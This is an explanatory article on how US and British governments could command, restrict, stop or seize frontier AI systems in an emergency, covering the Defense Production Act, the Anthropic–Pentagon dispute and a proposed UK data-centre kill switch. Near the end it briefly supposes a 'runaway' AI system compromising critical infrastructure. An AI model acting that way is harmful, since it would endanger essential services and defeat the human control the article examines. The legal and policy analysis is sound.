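# Government command over strategic AI computing systems in emergencies

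## What it means for a government to command an AI computing system

A government commands a powerful AI computing system when a political leader, or an agency acting for that leader, can decide who may use it, for which purposes, and whether it runs. Governments normally buy AI services much as other customers do. In a war, an epidemic or a large cyberattack, a leader may want more from a system than the contract allows, or may want it switched off.

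The systems at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. Each model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are learned from data and determine how the model turns a request into an answer. A model also needs compute, the field's term for chips, data centres and electric power. Anyone who has the weights and enough compute can run the model without its developer's consent.

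Training produces the weights by passing vast amounts of text and other data through the model on thousands of chips that work together as one machine. After each batch, the software adjusts the weights slightly to improve the model's predictions. This takes weeks or months, and further rounds teach the model to follow instructions and to decline some of them. Once the weights are fixed, the company can serve the model to users, which engineers also call inference. It puts copies of the weights on many separate groups of chips, and each copy handles a share of the requests that arrive over a network. In an emergency, a company can move serving capacity from one customer to another in minutes because most requests are short, but some of what a leader might ask for requires retraining the model, which takes longer.

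### Who can give instructions to the machines

Most frontier models run in commercial data centres, which the AI company owns or rents from a cloud provider. Customers, including government agencies, can use their accounts only to send requests and get answers. Only the operators, the scientists and engineers who train, test and run the system, hold the credentials to start a training run, change a filter or take a model offline. Ministers have no such credentials, and the operators answer to the company's chief executive. Where a cloud provider owns the building, its engineers control the power supply and physical access.

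Governments also own large computers. In the United States, the main ones for science belong to the Department of Energy and its 17 national laboratories. Since November 2025, the department has been joining them into a single AI platform under the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up research with AI. The executive order that created the programme, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), makes the energy secretary responsible for running the platform and lets the secretary put a political appointee in charge of daily operations. The president's science adviser provides general leadership. FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* identifies the director as Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science. The president therefore commands the platform through a short chain of officials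 whom the president can dismiss. The order covers both training and inference, and requires the secretary to set strict procedures for vetting users. It has no provisions for emergencies, so it leaves open whether a crisis team would get priority over a fusion experiment that needs the same chips.

The government owns only part of the computing the Mission uses. Jamison (2026), in *The Genesis Mission*, describes two new machines at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Discovery and Lux, and classified AI work at the agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. But the order also counts computing "available through industry partners" among the platform's resources, and Broadband Breakfast, in *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026), reported that the speed-up Gil promises depends on access to Silicon Valley companies' big AI computers.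 The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) put the first year's portfolio at 297 projects. Gil told an audience that these had secured $2.5 billion in computing and technology from partners, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. A president can order the laboratories to interrupt the work on their own machines, but use of the partners' machines is subject to agreements.

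A company's model can also run inside the government's own closed networks. The US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War under a September 2025 executive order, announced in *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* that eight firms would supply AI to its classified networks for "lawful operational use". These networks are Impact Level 6, for secret data, and Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense (2026) calls a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. Anthropic, which is not among the eight, says national security agencies have used Claude for purposes including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

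Who controls a model on such a network depends on how the company delivered it. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted as undisputed that once Anthropic provides Claude to the department or a contractor, the company cannot access, alter or shut down the model, or see what users type. Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare bind the department only by contract. A monitor on the government version records risk scores for prompts, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores.

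OpenAI describes nearly the reverse in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It says that the department reaches the model only through the cloud, that OpenAI runs and updates the filters around it, that engineers with security clearance stay involved, and that the company could end the contract if the government broke its terms. This is OpenAI's own account of a contract it had reason to defend. Google's deal lies somewhere between the two. The Next Web reported that the department connects directly to Google's software on networks cut off from the internet and can request changes to the safety settings. Axios's *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google agreed to make such changes, whereas OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own settings.

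So knowing that a model runs "on classified networks" does not settle who commands it. Anthropic shapes Claude before delivery but has no influence over it afterward. A federal appeals court held in September 2026 that the department could reasonably fear what the company might build in, as the Associated Press reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Under OpenAI's arrangement, company staff still operate controls after delivery and could refuse to change them.

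### From the leader to the chips

An order to a commercial data centre passes through several people. The leader tells an agency, which needs an official with the authority to issue the order and usually a lawyer to say what that authority is. The official contacts the company's chief executive, who instructs the operators. They log in and change the settings of the scheduler, the software that assigns work to chips. The scheduler checks whether the login has permission and whether chips are free. It cannot check whether the order was lawful or wise, so a person further up the chain has to judge that.

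Delay is most likely near the top, because nobody knows which official is authorized to sign or the agency has no phone number for reaching the company at night. Outright refusal is easiest for the chief executive, who can bargain, decline or go to court, as Anthropic's did in early 2026 when the department demanded that the company drop its last two restrictions.

Operators can also question an order. They can say that a change is unsafe, work slowly, go public or resign, though this may not stop it. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent Google's agreement with the Pentagon, as Fortune (2026) reported, but Google signed it anyway. Refusal could have more effect on an order that arrives at night, when only a handful of engineers are on call. One person could then delay the change by hours, especially in a company that requires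 two people to approve a sensitive change. However, thin staffing might also make it easier to find an engineer who will comply.

This chain does not include the chief executive when the government owns the machine. If a copy of the weights has been delivered to a classified network, the chain includes no one from the company, and everyone who could object works for the government or one of its contractors.

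### Four kinds of command

Priority access is a government's claim to be served before other customers. The model itself stays the same. A contract clause or a legal order can establish the claim, and an operator then raises the government's share of computing capacity in the scheduler. The government agency must supply accounts, data and people with work for the model, and it may well take longer to get ready than the company.

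Removing use restrictions goes further, because a restriction can exist in several places at once. A signature can remove a contract term, and an operator can switch off a filter on requests and answers for one account, but neither can undo a refusal the model learned in training. The District Court noted in its order that nobody can update a Claude model like conventional software. Anthropic must train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving it for use. Preparing a version in advance saves that time. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then had to work with the government and outside partners to loosen the model's restrictions for the agency's work. National security users already had a version with fewer limits.

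A stop order is an official order to suspend a model or to shut down the facility that runs it. An agency can stop its own use quickly. When President Trump told federal agencies in February 2026 to cease using Anthropic's products, the government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, while the Department of War gave its own units 180 days to remove it. The difference probably reflects how deeply each agency had built the model into its work. Stopping a model for everyone is harder, because every operator who runs a copy must cooperate, or the government must take physical control of the buildings where the copies run.

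In a takeover, the government assumes ownership or day-to-day control of the system. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, threatened something short of this in 2026 when he raised using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 US law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to serve the department without restrictions. To control a system in practice, the government needs the weights, the compute, the credentials and staff who are willing to stay. Legal ownership does not by itself provide any of these, so officials could own a data centre and still be unable to log in to it.

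### An example at 2 a.m.

Suppose a head of government learns at 2 a.m. that intruders have broken into the power grid's control systems and that two regions have lost electricity. The national cyber agency wants to use AI to search the grid's records for traces of the intruders. The leader makes three demands. Company A must give the agency half its serving capacity. It must also lift the restriction that keeps its model from writing code to break into computers, because the agency hopes to disable the machines the attack is coming from. Company B must stop running its model entirely, because an analyst thinks the attackers are using it.

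Suppose Company A serves its model on 100,000 chips, customers are using 70,000 of them, and the government orders the company to give half the fleet to an agency. The agency gets the 30,000 idle chips first. The other 20,000 come from customers, who lose a little over a quarter of what they were using. An engineer can change the scheduler in minutes once the chief executive agrees, but somebody has to choose which customers lose service, and they may include hospitals and the grid companies' own repair teams. By 9 a.m. customers need 95,000 chips and have only 50,000, so the same order now leaves them 45,000 short, nearly half of what they need.

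The engineer might also ask what the agency will do with 50,000 chips. If it has accounts for 200 analysts and has not yet received the grid's records, most of the chips will sit idle. The agency asked for half at 2 a.m. because that sounded like enough. After five minutes of discussion, it could issue a smaller order that does the same job.

The demand to lift the restriction starts with a phone call. This has a near precedent. Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policies. In the invented case, an executive at Company A waives the contract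 term by 2.30. Switching off the filter for the agency's account takes perhaps another hour, most of it spent checking that the exemption applies only to that account, because a mistake would give the attackers the same capability. The model still declines half the requests because it learned to decline them in training. If Company A already has a less restricted version, operators can load it before dawn. Otherwise, the leader has to wait days or weeks despite the order.

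Company B's chief executive asks for the evidence and is told that one analyst has a suspicion. If she complies anyway, her operators can withdraw the model from the company's own service within minutes. Copies at a cloud provider have to be shut down by that firm's operators, and only the government can stop a copy on a classified network. If the attackers have stolen the weights, the order does not affect their copy, while a utility that was using the model to plan the restart of its power stations loses access to it. If she refuses, the leader can block the model on government networks, go to a judge, or send people to cut the power to the data centre. Sending people in comes close to taking over the data centre, and nobody has yet asked who would run it afterwards.

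In an emergency, the first question is how a leader could gain command of the system, whether through law, contract or ownership, and whether the machines would then do what the order required. The second is how pressure from the top of a government affects engineers who may know that a demand is mistaken and have minutes to say so. Someone also has to judge when saving hours is worth skipping a review. Direct evidence on all of this is scarce, and most of it dates from 2026.

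## American statutes and court rulings

In the 2 a.m. example, a lawyer has to tell the head of government the legal authority for each demand. In the United States, that authority must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution. A president who has neither can still issue the order. The best-known example is Harry Truman's 1952 order to seize steel mills.

### The steel seizure of 1952

During the Korean War, the steelworkers' union and the steel companies could not agree on wages, and the union called a strike for 12.01 a.m. on 9 April 1952. President Truman believed a stoppage would cut off weapons to troops in the field. A few hours before the deadline, he ordered Charles Sawyer, the secretary of commerce, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to carry on as managers for the government. Truman reported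 the seizure to Congress the next morning and again on 21 April, and Congress took no action.

The companies obeyed under protest and went to court. On 9 April, a federal judge refused to halt the seizure. Another judge blocked it on 30 April, but an appeals court suspended his order the same day. On 2 June, 55 days after the seizure, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that Truman had acted without authority. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that no statute allowed the seizure and that Congress had rejected a proposal for such a power in 1947. He added that the president's role as commander in chief did not allow him to take private property to keep factories working. The dissenters argued that Truman had protected weapons programmes that Congress had approved, and had told Congress at once so that it could overrule him. The government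 returned the mills, the workers walked out, and the strike lasted more than seven weeks.

When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, the two-year-old Defense Production Act (DPA) contained a procedure for taking property. Truman didn't use it because he had only hours to act, and the government's lawyers called it "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming for the crisis which was at hand". He kept the mills for less than two months.

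Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result, and later courts have relied on his separate opinion more than on Black's. He sorted presidential acts into three categories by what Congress had done. A president who acts with Congress's authorization is at his strongest, because he has his own powers and everything Congress can delegate. Where Congress has been silent, the two may share authority in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", and the outcome depends more on events than on legal theory. A president who defies the expressed or implied will of Congress is at his weakest, and wins only if the Constitution gives the power to him alone. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last category because Congress had set other procedures for seizing property and Truman had followed none of them.

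### What a president can order under the DPA

Congress let the requisition power in the Defense Production Act lapse in 1953, along with the Act's controls on wages and prices. The Act's remaining powers of compulsion are in Title I (50 U.S.C. 4511). *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains how they might apply to AI.

The president can require a company to perform government contracts before anyone else's, which gives priority access a legal basis. Agencies regularly use this power in defence procurement, including for software and IT services, and Rozenshtein regards the authority as well established. Commerce Department regulations normally give a company 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject such an order, but in an emergency the government can demand an answer in as little as six hours. The act also protects a company that complies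 from damages claims by the customers it displaces. If Company A in the 2 a.m. example sets aside a hospital's requests to fill a priority order, the hospital cannot sue it for breach of contract.

The president can also "require acceptance and performance" of a contract by anyone he finds capable of carrying it out. This could force a company to supply the government even if it has never done so or has decided to stop.

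Allocation is the broadest power. The president may decide who gets scarce goods, services or the use of a plant, and how much they get, "upon such conditions" as he thinks national defence requires. The government used this power in the Korean War to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Trump and Biden administrations used it to direct medical supplies, vaccines and test kits. Presidents have otherwise rarely used it since the 1950s, according to James Baker, a former chief judge of the US appeals court for the armed forces, whose work Rozenshtein draws on. Judges have therefore had few occasions to define its limits.

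A person who wilfully disobeys a Title I order risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier AI company, but its chief executive would probably take the risk of prison seriously.

The Defense Production Act's powers depend on a link to national defence, which Congress has defined loosely. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the definition includes military and energy production, homeland security, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. A cyberattack on the power grid clearly qualifies. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that administrations of both parties have used an ever wider definition to subsidize industries they favour. For an AI company, the broad definition leaves little room to argue that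 a crisis falls outside the act, so a lawsuit would have to focus on what the government demanded.

### An existing model or a new one

The most disputed demand in 2026 was for a model without the developer's limits on its use. Rozenshtein's analysis, written the day after Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the DPA in February, separates two things the government might want. It could demand the existing Claude model without the contract terms that ban certain uses, or demand that Anthropic retrain Claude so that the model stops refusing.

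The government can argue that removing the limits in the contract would not change the product, because the model's weights and capabilities would stay the same. It can also argue that the allocation power lets the president set the terms on which a user receives a service. Anthropic can answer that the limits are part of the service. It sells Claude to no one without them, so the government would be demanding something new, and Congress never clearly said that companies must supply things they do not make. Agencies such as the Federal Emergency Management Agency have assumed that Congress did impose this duty. Baker replies that such a duty "ought to be clearly stated in the law".

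The Commerce Department's regulations give both the government and the company an argument. A company may reject a priority order for an item it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. Both exceptions apply unless the department directs otherwise, which it could do the same night in an emergency. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording on allocation gives the government the stronger case, though he quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock's view that neither side has "a slam dunk". That seems right for contract terms, but it is less clear for a filter that the company runs on its own machines, which Rozenshtein does not treat separately. An exemption from the filter looks like one more condition of sale if the company already switches the filter off for some accounts, but if it has never done so, the government is asking it to build and test an exemption.

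Retraining looks much more like a new product. The government could still argue that the Defense Production Act (DPA) covers it, because the act's definition of services includes the development of critical technology. The nearest precedent is from 2015 and 2016, when the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old statute that lets courts fill gaps in procedure. A magistrate judge in New York refused one request because he thought the FBI wanted a power that Congress had chosen not to grant. In the DPA, Congress expressly gave the president a power to compel, so the government would start from a stronger position against Anthropic than the FBI had against Apple.

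Retraining would also raise a free speech question that no court has settled. If a company's decisions about how to train a model are editorial choices, like a newspaper's decisions about what to print, then an order to remove the model's refusals compels the company to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends. The government could reply that it is buying a tool, and that Anthropic remains free to publicly condemn how the government uses it.

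Once a less restricted version of a model exists, as one did for Claude's national security users, the government can demand it as an existing product, and the objections to forced retraining no longer apply. A company that trains such a version to prepare for an emergency therefore gives up, without intending to, its best legal ground for refusing.

The argument that a government demand goes too far rests partly on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly when it gives the executive a power of vast economic or political importance. Rozenshtein concedes that the doctrine is an awkward fit for the Defense Production Act, because Congress plainly meant to authorize some compulsion. He concludes that the government's position weakens as its demand moves away from priority access to something the company already sells.

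### Reports, and chips for a public cloud

The first use of the DPA on AI developers was much milder. In October 2023, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the government about training runs above a very high computing threshold, safety test results, and how they protected their weights. Biden relied on Title VII, which lets the president collect information from industry. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, before the department finished the rule. Rozenshtein thinks the episode makes it harder for a company to argue that the DPA does not apply to AI at all. A court could learn little from it about compulsion under Title I, since a company that reports on a model still decides who uses it.

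Another proposal would use the act to acquire chips for a public cloud, a government-owned computing service for agencies and researchers. A priority order could put the government ahead of commercial buyers at a chipmaker, and Title III, which covers loans, subsidies and purchases, could supply the money. According to the Congressional Research Service, the fund for such purchases may carry no more than $750 million from one year to the next, apart from money already committed. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, that would buy 25,000 chips, a quarter of Company A's fleet in the 2 a.m. example, with nothing left for buildings or power. Purchases above $50 million to fix one industrial shortfall also need an act of Congress, unless the president waives the requirement because of an emergency or a severe shortfall. Trump used that waiver for a series of energy projects in April 2026, so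 the requirement may not limit a president for long in practice.

Such a purchase would have to serve national defence, which is easier to show for a cloud reserved for cyber defence than for one open to university chemists. It would also take months, because the chips have to be made and installed, so the proposal is a way to prepare for an emergency. A government that owned the chips would no longer need to displace hospitals from a commercial provider's queue, but it would still need someone's model weights to run on its chips.

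### The act's expiry, and the bill to change it

Title I of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service counts at least 53 renewals of the act's provisions since 1950. Congress has let them lapse at least twice in the past forty years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025.

The act was due to expire on 30 September 2026. A one-sentence section of H.R. 6500, a stopgap spending law, moved the date to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). Trump signed the law on 2 September (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026). On 30 November, Trapnell reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026) that Congress had only a few working days left to pass another stopgap. The House version of the annual defence bill would extend the DPA through 2031, Breaking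 Defense reported in July (*House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, 2026). On 3 December, The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026) still listed that bill as pending. If neither bill passes in time, the president will lose the power to issue new Title I orders until Congress acts, and would have to respond to an attack on the grid by asking companies for help or using another statute.

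The House Financial Services Committee has also voted 41 to 0 to approve a bill that would rewrite parts of the Defense Production Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 7688, would extend the act to September 2031. In June the bill's sponsor filed an amendment with the House Rules Committee (2026) to add its language to the defence bill.

The bill's main change to Title I would let the government use the powers only to address a national emergency or natural disaster that the president has declared, or a public health emergency that the health secretary has determined. The Congressional Research Service suggests that this could restrict Title I as a whole, but the wording may be narrower. The bill would add the condition to subsection (b) of section 4511, which currently limits only orders that "control the general distribution of any material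 in the civilian market". A judge who read it literally would apply the emergency test to a scheme for rationing chips across the country, but not to an order for one company to serve the Pentagon. A president can also declare a national emergency with a signature, so meeting the condition would delay an order by perhaps an hour.

Other changes in H.R. 7688 might matter more to an AI company. It would strike "or appropriate" from the test of what is "necessary or appropriate" for national defence, giving a company a little more room to argue. It would limit controls on civilian distribution to a year, with one extension of up to 180 days, and raise the maximum fine under Title I from $10,000 to $100,000. The government could not use the act's money to buy shares that brought its holding in a company to 15 percent or more, which would prevent a gradual takeover by purchase. The bill does not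 address whether a company must supply a product on terms it offers to nobody, the question that divided Anthropic and the department.

### Export controls, sanctions law and the communications power

Congress wrote the Defense Production Act mainly to get things produced, so a president who wants to stop an AI model has to rely on another legal authority. Commerce Department regulations do allow an allocation directive to require a company to stop or reduce production of an item, but the government would use this to free materials for defence. It would have to explain how switching off an AI model promotes national defence in the same sense.

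Export control law lets the government act quickly. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends software or technology abroad, or releases technology to foreign nationals inside the United States. It can impose the requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect. In August 2022 the chipmaker Nvidia received such a letter about sales of its best AI chips to China, weeks before the government published a general rule. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration abandoned it in May, two days before companies had to comply.

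Export-control powers apply most clearly when a file of model weights crosses a border. They apply less clearly when a customer abroad queries a model in Virginia, because the Commerce Department has traditionally not treated remote use of software as an export. They do not cover use by an American customer in Ohio, but a company that could not reliably tell foreigners from Americans among its users or staff might withdraw a model from everyone to be safe. A company would also have trouble getting a judge to intervene, because Congress exempted these decisions from the usual procedure for challenging agencies in court. It would have to argue that the order violates the Constitution or goes beyond the statute.

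The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the basis of most American sanctions, is worded more broadly. Once the president declares an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad, he may "direct and compel", block or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. These powers would cover an order to cut off a foreign customer or an attacker's account. A government lawyer might try to stretch the act to cover an American AI company with foreign shareholders, since it applies to "any interest". The act permits confiscation only of certain foreign-owned property, and only when the United States is in armed hostilities or under attack.

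Courts have differed widely in how quickly they stopped emergency measures under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. In September 2020 the Trump administration used the act to ban downloads of the video app TikTok. A federal judge blocked the ban nine days after the government announced the details, and hours before it was due to take effect, because Congress had exempted personal communications and the exchange of information from the act. A company that sells a chatbot would make the same argument about its model's answers. The emergency tariffs of 2025 also relied on the act. A trade court ruled against them that May, but the government kept collecting them during its appeals, and importers paid for about a year. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act's power to regulate imports does not include tariffs. The tariffs lasted longer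 partly because the government can refund them, whereas an app cannot recover the new users it loses during a months-long ban.

The tariff ruling, which Rozenshtein cites as a warning to a president who would stretch the DPA, is a weaker warning than it looks. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, and the other three reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation. A lower court interpreting the DPA's much more explicit language of compulsion could follow the ruling and still side with the government.

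The wartime communications power, 47 U.S.C. 606, comes closest to authorizing both a shutdown and a takeover of AI computing systems. Congress passed it in 1934 with telephones, telegraphs and radio in mind. Once the president proclaims a war or a threat of war, he may close any facility for wire communication or let a government department use or control it, with fair compensation to the owner. For radio stations, any national emergency is enough. The Communications Act defines wire communication to include the equipment and services incidental to sending signals by wire or cable, and the government could argue that this covers data centres because they send signals over cables. The owner would answer that the building exists to compute, and that the government's reading would let a president shut any office with an internet connection. Presidents have not used the power on the internet,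 so no judge has had to choose between these readings.

A part of the Selective Service Act of 1948, the military draft law, is also still in force. It lets the president take possession of a company's plant and run it if the company refuses an order for articles or materials that Congress has authorized for the armed forces. Whether access to an AI model counts as an article is an open question.

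### The four commands in Jackson's categories

A president who claims priority access acts with Congress's authorization, at least while Title I is in force. For contract limits, the category is in dispute, because the government would say that Congress authorized the order and the company would say that it never did. A takeover is the hardest to defend. Congress gave the president a general power to requisition property but let it expire in 1953. The lapse alone might count as silence, which would leave the president in the "zone of twilight". But Congress has kept narrower seizure powers with their own conditions in the draft law and the communications law, much as it had in 1952. A president who ignored those conditions would be in a legal position similar to Truman's when he seized the steel mills that year.

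| Command | Authority | Main legal doubt | Likely speed of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority access | DPA Title I, priority for government orders | Little doubt for an existing service, unless Congress has let the act lapse | A court could act within days, but the company would probably have complied already |
| Removing contract limits | DPA Title I, compelled acceptance and allocation | Whether a model without the limits is an existing product | A temporary order within days; a final ruling after months |
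| Removing refusals by retraining | DPA Title I, using the definition of services | Whether the government can compel a new product, and compelled speech | Probably a first ruling before the retraining is finished |
| Stop order | Export controls or sanctions law for foreign users; 47 U.S.C. 606 in a war or threat of war | No statute clearly covers stopping a model for all American users | Days, as with TikTok, or about a year, as with the tariffs; export orders are harder to challenge |
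| Takeover | 47 U.S.C. 606 or the draft law, each within narrow conditions | *Youngstown*, because the general requisition power lapsed in 1953 | In 1952, 22 days to an injunction and 55 to a final ruling |

The times in the table favour whoever acts first. Suppose a president orders a company at 2 a.m. to lift its contract limits on an agency's use of its system, and the company sues that morning. If a judge grants a temporary order three days later, the agency has already had three days of unrestricted use, and an attack on the grid may be over by then. An order to retrain the system gives the company more time, because retraining takes days or weeks and a judge can stop it partway through. Courts are therefore best placed to review the demand that takes longest to carry out.

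### What happens before a court rules

Rozenshtein expects that a company under a formal DPA order would comply under protest and ask a judge to intervene, as the steel companies did, because refusal carries criminal penalties. He also argues that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change Anthropic's behavior. Baker writes more generally that in some cases "the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage," without anyone invoking the law. If a company gives way after a phone call, no judge sees the demand. A company may also refuse, as Anthropic did, and the government may punish it by means unrelated to the DPA.

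The statutes specify which official may sign which order, and *Youngstown* indicates how a court would probably treat an order that nobody had authority to sign. A lawyer who had read only the statutes in April 1952 would have said that the government could not take the mills, but Sawyer held them for 55 days under such an order, and the companies' presidents managed them for him.

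## British, European and Chinese emergency law

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets British ministers make temporary regulations with nearly the force of an act of Parliament. They could therefore write a rule for stopping or taking over an AI model during the emergency itself, whereas an American president has to adapt statutes that Congress wrote for telegraph offices, foreign assets and army supplies.

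### Britain's general emergency power

The act defines an emergency as an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the United Kingdom, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life and disruption of energy supplies, communications or health services. The blackout in the 2 a.m. example would qualify, even if the attackers were abroad.

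The King normally makes emergency regulations by Order in Council, on the advice of ministers. If arranging an Order would cause serious delay, the prime minister, a secretary of state or a Treasury commissioner can make the regulations alone. Whoever makes them must be satisfied that an emergency exists or is about to begin, that the measures are necessary, urgent and proportionate, and that existing law might be too slow or too weak.

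The regulations can do almost anything an act of Parliament can, including requisition property with or without compensation. In principle that covers all four kinds of command. A minister could put an agency ahead of Company A's other customers, cancel the contract terms that limit its use of the model, order a model withdrawn, or take possession of a data centre. The wording would also allow an order to retrain a model, though a minister would struggle to show that it was urgent if the work took weeks. Regulations cannot conscript people, ban strikes, amend the Human Rights Act or create an offence that carries more than three months in prison. A chief executive who refused an order would therefore risk a shorter sentence than under the American Defense Production Act.

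Ministers must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as they reasonably can. The regulations lapse seven days after they are put before Parliament unless both Houses approve them. If Parliament is away for longer than five days, it must be recalled. Approved regulations still lapse 30 days after ministers made them, although ministers can then make new ones. Courts can strike them down at any point. But a cyberattack can be over in less than a week, so the agency might have finished using an order before Parliament votes on it.

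Ministers did not use these powers even in the Covid-19 pandemic. They relied on public health law and on a new act that Parliament passed within a week. A lawyer asked at short notice to advise on using the powers would therefore have no precedent to follow, and would first have to explain why no ordinary statute was sufficient.

### A power to switch off data centres

The Civil Contingencies Act does not require data centres to prepare for a shutdown. In 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment that would add this requirement to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill on the security of the networks behind essential services. The bill already brings large data centres under its security rules, according to Westminster Brief's copy of a July Lords debate. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter limits on AI, helped Sobel with the proposal, according to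 its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Eleven other MPs signed the amendment, including Conservatives and a member of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party.

*Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026) would allow regulations that give a secretary of state "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system it runs. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important network had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result was a "catastrophic risk". The clause defines a catastrophic risk as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, a significant weakening of national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

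In the 2 a.m. example, the intrusion into the grid meets the first condition and the blackout probably meets the third. The second would be harder to meet, because only one analyst suspects that the attackers are using Company B's model. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than proof, but the minister would want more than a hunch before switching off a service that hospitals use.

The clause would do less against dangerous research than its supporters suggest. In Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, said the clause would also help if someone were developing superintelligent AI on British soil. But an AI system counts as "used or deployed" only if a substantial number of people in the country, or the operators of essential services, can use it. A model still in training would normally fall outside that definition,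 even if its test results were alarming. The minister also could not act until a network had been compromised.

The preparation requirements may be the more useful part. Operators of data centres that train or run AI would have to install shutdown equipment, keep a secure line open to the minister and hold regular drills. These duties address the delays most likely at the top of the chain of command, such as those that arise when an agency has no number to call at night. Breaching the duties would be an offence. If the minister reasonably believed that an operator had committed this offence or was about to, officials could close the premises or turn off the systems themselves.

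Operators could then ask the High Court to confirm, change or cancel the measures, or to order compensation. The clause requires only written notice of action already taken, as soon as reasonably practicable, although Computer Weekly wrote that operators would get as much notice as possible. The special right of challenge applies only to these enforcement measures, not to the original shutdown order, so an operator who obeyed at once would probably have to rely on ordinary judicial review.

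Parliament would have less control than it has under the Civil Contingencies Act. The minister would have to report to it within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House, but the order would need no vote and would not expire. A data centre could reopen only after reporting on the incident and taking steps to prevent another.

### What the government offered instead

MPs debated Sobel's clause on 16 June, along with a large group of other proposals, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The government had not endorsed it. In September Lord Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power in the House of Lords. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reported that he called it a "vital safety net" that could halt a runaway system before it compromised critical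 infrastructure. Sobel's clause would not allow this, because its power would apply only after the compromise. By then Sobel was planning a separate bill that would "effectively halt the development of superintelligent AI", according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

The government's amendments in the House of Lords' *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) would widen a different set of powers. A minister could direct a company that provides an essential service to stop using, disable or modify a product from a supplier anywhere in the world. The minister would have to consider the direction necessary and proportionate to a risk to national security, a much easier test than Sobel's catastrophic risk requirement. If national security required it, the minister could skip consultation and order the company to keep the direction secret.

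Such a direction could make a British power company stop using a foreign AI model overnight. It would stop use by one customer or group of customers at a time, and the model would keep running for everyone else. Both Houses would normally have to approve regulations naming the kinds of company that ministers could direct. In an urgent case ministers could make the regulations first, but the regulations would lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approved them. Long parliamentary breaks would not count towards the 28 days, and anything done in the meantime would remain valid.

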